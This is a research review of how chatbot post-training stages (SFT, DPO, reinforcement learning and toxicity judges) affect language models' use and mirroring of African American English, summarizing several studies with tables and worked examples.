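The pretrained model associated both unfavorable and favorable traits with AAE, and neutral traits slightly with SAE. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that training changed these covert attitudes only marginally. That is a fair description of RLOO, which raised the score for unfavorable traits from 0.353 to 0.426, so these traits went from roughly 42% to roughly 53% more likely after AAE text. It fits DPO less well, because DPO more than doubled the association between unfavorable traits and AAE. These averages have no error estimates,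 so some of the changes may be noise.

The small change after RLOO is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't change attitudes, because the training hardly seems to have worked. *Aligning to What?* reports in its appendix the average OffsetBias-RM reward for 1,000 replies from each model. Training was supposed to raise this reward, but it fell slightly, from −6.84 for the pretrained model to −7.10 for the RLOO model. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta trained far more extensively, scored −4.74.

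It is also not entirely clear which reward model the researchers used. A footnote in the appendix lists ArmoRM and two replies per prompt, while the main text lists a different reward model and four replies. The average ArmoRM score rose only from 0.062 to 0.064 after RLOO, compared with 0.095 for Llama 3 Instruct. With either reward model, the policy's reward increased only slightly, if at all.

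Barnhart and colleagues found that a model's association scores changed less during DPO if it had first gone through SFT. For traits in the matched test, the average change was 0.053 with SFT and 0.175 without it. They describe this as SFT making the biases more rigid. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 preference examples into AAE, hoping that more exposure to the dialect would reduce extreme associations, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

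The translated data could not have taught the model to prefer AAE to SAE, because both the preferred and the rejected replies were in AAE. Testing whether preference training can protect the dialect would require pairs in which an AAE reply is preferred to an equally good SAE reply.

Another limit of association scores is that they measure how a model treats people who write in AAE (the fourth outcome), not how the model itself writes. A model could stop using AAE entirely, or learn to write it fluently, and still associate its speakers with laziness. The 1,000 replies from each model might have shown a change in writing, but the researchers generated them only to check the rewards.

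### The missing experiment

A direct test would need a toxicity classifier that over-flags AAE, reinforcement learning against its scores, and a count of dialect features in the model's replies before and after training. It would also need some prompts unrelated to toxicity to detect whether the bias spreads. Each existing study lacks at least one of these.

| Study | Toxicity scores or labels? | Reinforcement learning? | What it measured about AAE |
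|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | Perplexity and the quality of continuations |
| Welbl and colleagues | Yes | No | Loss and the toxicity of continuations |
| Faal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Barnhart and colleagues | No, a general reward model | Yes, in one of three methods | Attitudes toward its speakers |

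No later publication appears to fill the gap. Yang tested reward models but trained no chatbot against them. *DiaLLM* (2026) instead rewards a model for using a dialect. It scores replies with a classifier that detects 135 grammatical and lexical features of English dialects, and it targets Australian, British and Indian English. The dialect score is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the sum of the features' probabilities, so the first clear feature in a reply adds 0.69 and the tenth adds only 0.10. A similar classifier for AAE could count dialect features in a model's writing before and after training against a toxicity score.

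*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) provides the most relevant measurement of a change in writing. It tracks how readily ten families of open models match a user's dialect across the stages of ordinary chatbot training. Because that training did not isolate the effect of a toxicity score, the study can show at which stage models lose dialect, but not whether a biased toxicity classifier caused the loss.

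## At which stage of training do chatbots stop matching a user's dialect?

In the open models that researchers have traced stage by stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO remove most of the dialect matching, and the reinforcement learning that follows changes very little. The decline is clearest in British spelling. With software-generated AAE requests, most of the models barely matched the dialect even before SFT, so matching could not fall much further.

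In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) compared how sixteen language models continue existing dialogues. They found that instruction-tuned models adapt to a conversation's style less than pretrained ones. Their comparison covers style in general, not dialect specifically, and can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from those of preference training. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Zhizhuo Kou and colleagues later gave the same requests to every released stage of ten model families.

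### The requests and the models

The researchers started with 287 first-person requests for things such as advice, creative writing and small talk. Each request has nine versions: SAE, informal SAE, formal SAE, AAE, Appalachian English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), Nigerian Pidgin, British English and Australian English. In one matched pair, the SAE user mentions a sister "who keeps dragging me to the movies" and asks "Do you have any tips". The AAE user writes "keep dragging" and "Do y'all have any tips".

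The ten families are four sizes of OLMo 2, two Olmo 3 models, Tülu 3, two sizes of Tülu 2, and Zephyr. They provide less independent evidence than ten unrelated families would, because the Allen Institute for AI trained nine of them and, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 models follow the Tülu 3 recipe. A stage can also span more than one round of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that SFT for the chat model began from a model already fine-tuned for reasoning, so two rounds of training separate the pretrained model from the SFT model.

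### The convergence ratio

A reply can contain dialect just because it repeats the user's words. Kou and colleagues therefore ignored quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request. In the remaining text, they counted the places where the reply used a dialect feature and the places where it could have but used the SAE form. The density D is the first count divided by the sum of both. They then calculated:

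convergence ratio = (D of replies to dialect requests − D of replies to SAE requests) / (D of dialect requests − D of SAE requests)

Suppose the AAE requests use a dialect form in 40% of the possible places and the SAE requests never do. If the replies use one in 5% of places after AAE requests and 1% after SAE requests, the ratio is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.40, or 0.10. A ratio of 0 means the user's dialect made no difference, and 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests. For spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, where replies have few places a dialect form could appear, the researchers used features per 100 words instead of densities.

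For AAE, the ratio covers only "ain't", "done" for completed actions, "finna" and "gon", multiple negation, and "y'all". The researchers left out the dropped copula and the missing "-s" in "keep dragging" because, at some stages, their software wrongly detected them in more than half of the replies to SAE requests. They counted habitual "be" only in a separate competence test. A chatbot could therefore mirror some of the best-known AAE grammar and still get a ratio of zero.

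### Where mirroring declines

These are the ratios for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with the pretrained model reading each request as part of a written transcript between a user and an assistant:

| Stage | British spelling | Informal SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.171 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| After SFT | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| After DPO | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

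For British spelling, a little under half of the decline came with SFT and the rest with DPO.

The evidence for a decline at DPO is firmer than for one at SFT because the prompt format was the same before and after DPO. Mirroring of informal SAE fell in all ten families at this step, and mirroring of British spelling fell in nine. A pretrained model needs a different format from a chatbot, and the choice of format can greatly change the result. One pretrained model's ratio for informal SAE was 0.023 with the transcript but 0.413 with the chat template that the later stages use. Kou and colleagues therefore counted a decline at SFT only if it appeared with all three formats they tried. Of the six families they tested this way, three met this standard for British spelling and three for informal SAE.

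Seven families have a reinforcement learning stage, and it changed the ratio for British spelling by at most 0.009 in each of them. That is unsurprising for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a reward based on mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check, so an answer's dialect should rarely have affected it.

Olmo 3 is a better test because not all of its reward was checkable. For about 50,000 of the chat model's 171,950 prompts, a language model judged the quality of the reply, and the developers used no KL penalty. Still, the 7-billion-parameter model's ratio for British spelling fell only from 0.099 to 0.095, and its ratio for AAE stayed at about zero. This is weak evidence that a general judge leaves AAE mirroring intact, since the earlier stages had left almost none to remove. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies the general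 loss of variety and uses some Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Testing those models for dialect mirroring would show the effect of reinforcement learning alone more clearly.

Kou and colleagues also compared the pretrained and final versions of 12 other model families. The final version mirrored informal SAE less in all 12 families and British spelling less in nine, and no final version had an AAE ratio above 0.001. The AAE ratio fell most in IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, from 0.092 to 0.001.

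Five commercial chatbots, tested in October 2026 on 100 requests in each version, mirrored British spelling at 0.089 to 0.207 and AAE at no more than 0.009. But they mirrored Nigerian Pidgin at 0.116 (GPT-5.3) to 0.502 (Kimi K2.5), far more than any finished open model did. Evidently, chatbot training doesn't necessarily stop a model from answering in a stigmatized variety. The study doesn't explain why these chatbots mirror Nigerian Pidgin so much more than AAE.

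### AAE from software and AAE from people

The finding that pretrained models hardly mirror AAE depends on how the AAE was produced. The AAE grammar in the requests came from Multi-VALUE, a program that applies dialect rules to SAE text. Multi-VALUE's developers had speakers of several dialects, including AAE, check whether its output was grammatical, according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025). But grammatical text can still be unnatural, and Kou and colleagues did not adjust the number of dialect features in each request to match real writing.

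They did repeat the test with 225 tweets in AAE that people had translated into SAE. The results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model were quite different:

| Stage and prompt format | AAE requests made by software | AAE tweets written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, transcript | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Pretrained, plain text to continue | 0.022 | 0.080 |
| Pretrained, chat template | 0.017 | 0.150 |
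| After SFT | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| After DPO | 0.001 | 0.009 |

With two of the three formats, the pretrained model mirrored the tweets several times as much as it did the requests, and almost all of that mirroring was gone after SFT. So for AAE as people write it, the loss of mirroring may come mainly from SFT, before anyone has compared two replies.

Results with the transcript format provide no evidence for this, because mirroring was already near zero there. A model continuing plain text may also be extending the user's own tweet instead of answering it, and keeping to one speaker's dialect is different from adapting to someone else's. The researchers decided in advance to look for a ratio near zero after DPO and a decline from the pretrained model with every format. All five families they tested met the first condition, but only one of the four with an available pretrained model met the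 second.

### Able to write AAE, but only when asked

After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could still write AAE. When the instructions named the dialect and asked for a reply in it, the model used AAE features at 0.567 of the rate in authentic text, compared with 0.009 without that instruction. This measure, which differs from the convergence ratio, averages each feature's rate relative to authentic text, with each feature capped at 1. Tülu 3 scored 0.588 when asked and 0.009 by default, and the smaller Olmo 3 model scored 0.411 and 0.015.

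The model needed to be told which dialect to use. Telling it to match the user's style raised its convergence ratio only from 0.001 to 0.003 for AAE, but from 0.058 to 0.104 for British spelling.

These scores show that much of the ability survived post-training, but not how much was lost, because they all come from models that had already been through DPO. The scores also measure how often a feature appears, not whether a speaker would use it that way. Kou and colleagues point out that asking for a dialect can increase stereotyping, so a high score does not make a reply good. They had predicted that models would reach at least half the authentic rate for 70% of features, but no model did after they corrected the counts for detection errors.

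### What a training stage favors

Replies that are all in SAE can hide differences in what training encouraged. If a model's chance of replying in AAE falls from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, a few hundred replies will probably look the same. Kou and colleagues therefore measured the probabilities directly. For each request, they took an SAE reply and made a second version with the user's dialect features added. They then calculated how much a training stage had changed the log probability per token of each version, and combined the changes into a matching bonus:

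matching bonus = (change for the dialect reply − change for the SAE reply, after the dialect request) − (the same difference, after the SAE request)

Suppose that, after the AAE request, DPO lowers the dialect reply by 0.03 per token and raises the SAE reply by 0.01, a difference of −0.04. Suppose also that the difference after the SAE request is −0.03. The matching bonus is the first difference minus the second, or −0.01. DPO has discouraged the dialect reply for both users, but slightly more for the one who writes in AAE.

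DPO's bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten families. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it was −0.018 per token, while the bonus for British spelling was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. Over a 100-token reply, the AAE figure adds up to −1.8, which would reduce the odds of the AAE reply to about a sixth of what they would have been if DPO had treated the AAE user like the SAE user.

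The researchers then subtracted the average bonus for AAE and Singlish from the average for British and Australian spelling, adjusting for each reply's length and the probability the SFT model already gave it. The difference was positive in all ten families and averaged 0.020 per token. SFT had favored the same varieties, and by a larger margin in two of the four families where they measured it. The reinforcement learning stage again had little effect, with a bonus for AAE of −0.002 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

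The ten-out-of-ten result is less solid than it appears. Without the adjustment, the result reverses for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose DPO stage raised the probability of unlikely replies of all kinds, including those in AAE and Singlish. The researchers also chose the adjusted comparison after registering their plans. Their registered analysis gave a result in the same direction in nine families, but it was statistically clear in only two.

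The matching bonus would be a poor way to detect damage from training against the kind of toxicity judge described earlier. Perspective scores only the reply, so by the odds formula, training against it would lower the odds of an AAE reply by the same factor after both requests. If the replies were equally long, the two halves of the bonus would cancel, and the bonus would be zero even if the model had almost stopped using AAE. A researcher would have to look at each half separately to see the damage.

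### Prestige or familiarity?

Kou and colleagues ranked the varieties by social prestige, with British English at the top and AAE, Appalachian English, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin at the bottom. They predicted that the gap in mirroring between prestigious and stigmatized varieties would grow most during DPO. They also registered an alternative prediction that the gap would grow at every stage, as Yang found for other dialect gaps. The gap shrank in all ten model families. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it fell from 0.230 before SFT to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO, mainly because mirroring of British spelling started higher and so had more room to drop. The pretrained model's mirroring already followed the prestige ranking fairly well, so later training did not create that pattern.

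They also expected chatbots to answer users of stigmatized varieties more formally than users of equally informal SAE. After DPO, replies to users of stigmatized varieties were, if anything, slightly less formal, in 19 of 24 comparisons.

The evidence for a preference based on prestige comes mostly from the matching bonus, where the dialects differ in the type of feature as well as in prestige. Matching a British user means changing the spelling of a few words, whereas matching an AAE user can mean changing the grammar of a sentence. But the researchers note that British spellings and Singlish particles (short words such as "lah") both involve vocabulary, yet their bonuses had opposite signs in seven families, which suggests that grammar isn't the whole explanation.

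A model could favor British spelling over AAE because it has seen far more British spelling in good replies, without having learned anything about status. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted equivalent American and British words and spellings in public datasets for preference training, reward models and safety, and about 19% were British. Only 0.81% of the prompts in the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model triggered Kou and colleagues' detectors for AAE or Singlish, and many of those were probably false alarms. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of status, researchers would need a prestigious variety that is as rare in the data as AAE, or a stigmatized one that is as common as British spelling.

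The preference data also show little sign of a direct penalty on AAE. For 87% of the prompts that triggered the AAE detectors, the preferred and rejected replies contained the same amount of AAE, and the average difference was too small to distinguish from zero. DPO may have reduced mirroring by making the models write more like the preferred replies overall, nearly all of which were in SAE.

### Adding preference pairs that reward dialect

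These results come from models that other people had trained, so they can't establish what caused the decline. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated DPO themselves, starting from the SFT version of the smallest OLMo 2 model (1 billion parameters) and using 120,000 of the original preference pairs. They also added pairs in which the request was in AAE or Singlish, the preferred reply was in the user's dialect, and the rejected reply was the same text in SAE. Control runs used the same extra requests with two SAE replies.

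The added replies contained only some of the dialect features, and the main test counted the others. Otherwise, Kou and colleagues might have measured only how well the model had memorized their rules. In a Korean study, *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) trained models on software-generated dialect text and compared the gain in dialect use with the gain from real dialect data. When the software could produce the words used for scoring, the synthetic text seemed to achieve 91.8% of the real data's gain. When Han withheld those words from the software, the figure fell to 8.1%.

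| Added pairs | Share of all pairs | Gain in convergence ratio on held-out features, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.000 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.001 |
| 60,000 | 33% | 0.043 |

A run with 1,000 added pairs, close to the natural share of dialect prompts, had no effect either. The researchers had predicted a gradual rise with the number of pairs, and they added the largest amount to the experiment only after registering their plan. At that amount, all four training runs improved, one by 0.090 and the others by 0.023 to 0.030. Scores on an instruction-following test fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

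The model also mirrored dialect inaccurately. On the features it was trained on, it used AAE at only 17% to 47% of the user's rate, while in one run it used Singlish at more than nine times the user's rate. It also began adding 0.10 to 1.06 dialect features per 100 words to its replies to people who had written in SAE. A later, more carefully balanced set of pairs avoided most of this insertion. So preference training can teach a model to mirror AAE, but rewarding dialect is not enough to teach it when to use dialect or how much.

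The researchers also tried the reverse, adding up to 5,000 pairs that preferred the SAE reply to the dialect one. Nothing changed, because the model already replied in SAE.

An experiment with a toxicity classifier could easily produce the same misleading result. The recipes for OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 do not describe using a toxicity score as a reward, and *Zephyr* (2023) describes DPO on AI feedback, with no reinforcement learning. For OLMo 2's preference data, GPT-4o rated replies on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. If a developer trained one of these finished models against Perspective, AAE could become much less likely without visibly changing the replies. A researcher could detect this by comparing the probabilities of AAE replies before and after training, or could start with a model that still matches its users' dialect.

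## Could something other than the judge explain the loss of dialect?

A chatbot could lose AAE even if no judge penalized the dialect. Pretraining text contains very little AAE, later training tends to make a model's replies more alike, and the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seem to be almost entirely in SAE. These causes probably account for most of the loss in the open chatbots that researchers have traced so far. A biased judge could matter much more for a model that still uses AAE when training against the judge begins.

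### Scarcity in pretraining text

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) put AAE's share of documents in the web collection C4 at 0.07%. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied the same dialect tool to 12 open collections. The share ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. In the main collection used to train OLMo 2, it was about 0.02%, or one document in 5,000.

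Even these figures may be too high. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics read C4 texts that the tool had picked out. They found recognizable AAE in 45% of the texts that the tool rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, and in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. But the tool labels whole documents, so it misses AAE quoted on a page mostly in SAE.

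Much of the AAE in C4 doesn't represent how people write to a chatbot. The three readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features probably did not come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the documents that the tool identified in C4 shared phrases with hip hop lyrics.

Pretrained models already predict AAE less well before any judge has scored their replies. Yang gave nine pretrained models with 1 to 12 billion parameters the same reasoning problems in both dialects. The average loss was about 0.56 higher on the AAE versions, so perplexity was about 75% higher.

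Yang also computed the gradient for each problem, the direction in which training on that text would change the model's parameters. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no relationship. The SAE and AAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems. So changing the dialect altered the training update more than changing the problem did.

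That comparison is less striking because the SAE problems came from one benchmark and shared its format and formal style. Typing errors also had a similar effect, as randomly deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE problem gave a similarity of 0.36 with the original. The result may reflect unfamiliar spelling and wording in general. It still suggests that SAE text can only partly make up for missing AAE text. A similarity above zero means that a small training step on the SAE version should also improve predictions of the AAE version, but training on each version changes the model differently.

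The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is another possible cause. It might keep "building" whole but break "buildin" into several pieces. In a set of matched tweets, AAE averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE. To test whether this explained the models' lower accuracy on AAE problems, Yang made nine instruction-tuned models read every problem one character at a time. Neither dialect then had the advantage of whole-word tokens, so the accuracy gap should have shrunk if the tokenizer was responsible. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, a pattern that could easily be chance. A simple classifier could still identify the dialect from a model's internal activations with at least 86% accuracy.

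Yang's result shows that splitting the text differently at the time of use doesn't remove the gap. But the models had learned language with their usual tokenizers, so the test can't rule out any harm from tokenization during training, which would remain in their parameters.

If scarcity alone explained the loss, a model would use little AAE from the start, and other rare varieties would fare about as badly whether or not toxicity classifiers penalized them. A biased judge would cause a drop after the stage that used it, especially in the words and spellings it penalized most. Scarcity alone doesn't fit the stage-by-stage results in the previous section, where a pretrained model matched AAE tweets more than its fine-tuned version did in two of three prompt formats. The fine-tuned model could still produce AAE features when asked, so it had not simply failed to learn them.

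Toxicity filtering is partly why AAE is scarce in training data. A list of banned words removed 42% of the AAE documents from C4 but only 6.2% of the white-aligned ones, and Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove AAE.

### A general loss of variety

A model whose replies become more alike will lose its less common ways of writing, and AAE could be one of them. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of this narrowing in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning against a reward model. After reinforcement learning, 16 summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after SFT. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

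Reinforcement learning made summaries of different posts more alike. To check whether the reward model's preferences caused this, the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model for each post. The chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain the loss of variety.

The same check would be useful for dialect. If AAE remained after best-of-n selection but disappeared after reinforcement learning with the same judge, the training process would be a more likely cause than the judge's scores. The comparison would have to account for how strongly each method optimizes for those scores, because choosing among 16 replies may change the writing less than a long training run does.

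Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty (a larger β), which should keep the model closer to its SFT version and, by the odds formula, preserve more of the original variety. Instead, summaries of the same post became even less varied, so a developer can't assume that a stronger penalty will protect a dialect. The differences in variety between SFT and reinforcement learning also appeared in OPT models of five sizes. But all of these models are old, the results concern only summarization, and the researchers saw no meaningful differences in variety in models trained to follow general instructions.

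A more recent study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much a model's replies varied in meaning. The researchers took 16 replies per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, on 15 tasks. The table shows how much each training stage changed this variety, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
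|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning caused little loss of variety, whether or not SFT and DPO came first. Most of the loss occurred during SFT. DPO then reduced variety more in the Instruct model, which had more left. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it changed less overall, and it remained far less accurate at mathematics than the other two models.

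This is weak evidence about dialect, because the loss was in variety of meaning, not of wording. In stories, the score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 for the pretrained model to 0.80 for the Think model, while the score for varied meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AAE sentence and its SAE counterpart have the same meaning, so a model could stop writing in AAE with hardly any effect on the meaning score. It could also use a wider range of words than before while writing only in SAE.

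Evidence about grammar bears more directly on the loss of dialect. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had language models write opening paragraphs for New York Times articles from the headline and the first three words. They analyzed the sentences with a detailed formal grammar of English and compared pretrained models from 2023 with newer instruction-tuned ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types.

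| Source of the paragraphs | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Sentence fragments |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times journalists | 32% to 33% | 12% to 13% |
| Pretrained models from 2023 | 35% to 39% | 10% to 13% |
| Newer instruction-tuned models | 1% to 4% | 2% |

"I", "you" and "we" were more typical of the older models, and GPT-4o wrote very few quotations. A news story has few places for AAE outside quoted speech, so a model that stopped quoting people would use less AAE even if nothing had penalized the dialect. A researcher who counted AAE features per 1,000 words could mistake the loss of quotations for an effect on dialect. The density measure from the previous section would largely avoid this mistake.

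Gude and colleagues can't say whether instruction tuning caused the change. The newer models were also mostly larger and trained on more text, and they were prompted to write as a professional journalist.

Other evidence goes against a uniform narrowing. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between 2024 and 2026 by five developers, using 25 measures of content and form. Replies from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but replies from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. For example, the models came to differ more in how varied their vocabulary was and in how they opened and closed a reply.

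Qiu and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through training. Many of the differences in form between the two models were already large after SFT. Later stages increased some of these differences, such as in the use of headings, and reduced others, such as in how heavily the models used lists.

So models seem to settle into their own habits rather than one common style. That makes it harder to explain by narrowing alone why finished open models almost never match AAE, because some shared cause must have led them all to favor SAE. The scarcity of AAE could be that cause. If narrowing makes a model's most common way of replying even more common, it will favor SAE in every model that started out writing mostly SAE.

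### The em dash

Developers can also make the same writing habit more or less common. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by 12 chatbots from five companies, using about 10,000 words from most of the chatbots.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 |
| Published human essays, average | 3.2 |
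| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0 |

A narrowing that affected every model in the same way would not produce such a range. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 shows the habit can also change sharply between one company's models. Freeburg attributes the differences to "RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback, but uses the term for everything that happens after pretraining, including SFT. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a judge from the effect of example replies.

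Llama 3.1 8B was the only model Freeburg could compare before and after this training. The pretrained version used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the chatbot used none in about 9,200. Those counts are too small to show much. Freeburg did not have access to pretrained versions of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so the claim that their training increased em dashes is an inference from the finished chatbots.

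Chatbot training doesn't necessarily reduce a model's use of AAE, even if one company's chatbots use less of it after training. If two companies start from similar pretrained models and one chatbot keeps much more AAE, the difference probably comes from choices the companies made after pretraining.

### When narrowing would increase AAE

Narrowing and a biased judge should have opposite effects when a model already replies mostly in AAE. As a rough illustration, suppose narrowing squares the odds of an AAE reply, while a biased judge multiplies them by 0.05, as in the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.3 and a β of 0.1. Because the odds start above 1, narrowing would raise them and the biased judge would lower them.

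| AAE share before training | After narrowing alone | After the biased judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 94% | 17% |

When AAE starts at 10%, narrowing and the judge both nearly eliminate it, so a researcher would have trouble telling them apart. When it starts at 80%, narrowing makes it more common, while the judge makes it rare. Even a model that seldom uses AAE unasked could start that high if the prompts ask for AAE by name or include several earlier replies in it.

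### Example replies in SAE

SFT can remove a dialect because it trains the model to match how often each dialect appears in its example replies. If every example answers an AAE speaker in SAE, the model learns to do the same, even though nobody has given an AAE reply a low score.

Many of these examples now come from other chatbots. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Think model learned from about 2.3 million replies by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model, which builds on the Think model, learned from about 2.2 million more examples, including some from several OpenAI models. This second round restored some of the lost variety, and the researchers recommend taking examples from more models. That advice is plausible but untested, because the second set of examples also covered different tasks and left out the written reasoning.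 Adding more models would presumably do little for AAE if they all answered in SAE.

Chatbots used as teachers have usually been through preference training or reinforcement learning themselves. If training against a biased judge made a teacher avoid AAE, a student trained on that teacher's example replies would learn to avoid it too. So if a model lost the dialect during SFT, the judge used later in its own training could not have caused that loss, but the judges used to train its teachers might have.

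If the example replies cause the loss, it should appear before the model's own judge has scored anything. It should affect friendly and insulting AAE alike and shrink if the developer adds good replies in AAE. Replacing the judge should make no difference. The stage-by-stage trace fits this account fairly well, since AAE matching drops after SFT.

### How much could the judge still explain?

A toxicity judge probably explains very little of the dialect loss in the finished open chatbots, since their training recipes don't mention one and the stages before reinforcement learning had left almost no AAE matching to remove. There is much less evidence about models whose dialect is still intact when reinforcement learning begins, because researchers have hardly studied them.

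A shortage of AAE in the training data can also make a fair judge look biased. A model that has seen little AAE may write it clumsily, and a judge that scores quality would correctly give its AAE replies lower scores. To check whether the judge is biased, a researcher could have it score AAE replies written by people who speak the dialect. If those also scored lower than equally good SAE replies, clumsy writing could not be the reason.

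Several causes can combine, each reducing the dialect use that the others have left. Suppose a pretrained model answers AAE speakers in AAE 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. If SFT divides the odds by 10, the share falls to 2.4%. If a biased judge then divides them by 20, the share falls to about 0.12%. SFT lowers the share by 17.6 percentage points and the judge lowers it by 2.3, so SFT seems to cause nearly all of the loss, even though the judge has the stronger effect on the odds.

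If the judge came first, the share would fall from 20% to 1.2%, and SFT would then reduce it to the same 0.12%. The judge would now seem responsible for a drop of 18.8 percentage points and SFT for only 1.1. Measured in percentage points, whichever stage comes first appears to cause most of the drop. Measured in odds, SFT produces a tenfold reduction and the judge a twentyfold reduction in either order.

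## What does this do to people who write in a dialect?

A model can harm people who write in a dialect by changing their words to SAE, giving them worse answers, or wrongly refusing or warning them. Several open models tend to continue AAE text in SAE. A chatbot that replies in SAE isn't necessarily harming anyone, however, because many AAE speakers prefer SAE replies. At least one commercial chatbot has answered questions less accurately when they were written in AAE. The studies covered here barely cover refusals.

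### Rewriting toward SAE

When a model finishes or edits someone's writing, the result goes out under that person's name. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models keep to a writer's dialect when they continue a text. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE, then split each tweet and its translation into a beginning and an ending. Six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters chose between the AAE and SAE endings. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

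| Model | Chose the AAE ending after an SAE beginning | Chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Phi-4 | 20.9% | 40.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 50.6% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.8% | 63.4% |

Every model except DeepSeek-R1 chose AAE more often when the writer had started in AAE than when the writer had started in SAE. But even when the writer had started in AAE, four of the six models still chose SAE more often than AAE.

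These percentages depend on where the researchers split the sentences. With other split points, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning 60.1% of the time instead of 40.1%. The researchers explain that the SAE ending then often repeated or skipped a word where it joined the AAE beginning, so the models avoided it for reasons unrelated to dialect. That is plausible, but the exact figures are hard to trust. Gemma 3's result also fell from 63.4% to 42.9% on 2,000 pairs set aside to test a remedy.

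The researchers therefore rely more on the probability that each model gives to the two endings. Their bias score adds together SAE's lead in the two situations:

bias = [ln P(SAE ending) − ln P(AAE ending), after the SAE beginning] + [the same difference, after the AAE beginning]

The average score was positive for all six models, from 35 for Llama 3.1 70B to 89 for Gemma 3, and it changed little with the split point. However, a model can score high and still respond to the writer's dialect. Suppose SAE leads by 50 after an SAE beginning and by 10 after an AAE beginning. The score is 60, even though the AAE beginning removed most of SAE's lead. Gemma 3 had the highest score yet chose AAE endings most often after AAE beginnings, so the score may partly measure the low probability a model assigns to AAE spellings in any context.

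In every model, the score was highest for tweets with certain sentence patterns, especially negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". It was lower for tweets with habitual "be" or words such as "finna". But the researchers compared different tweets, not the same tweet with and without the feature, so other differences could have contributed.

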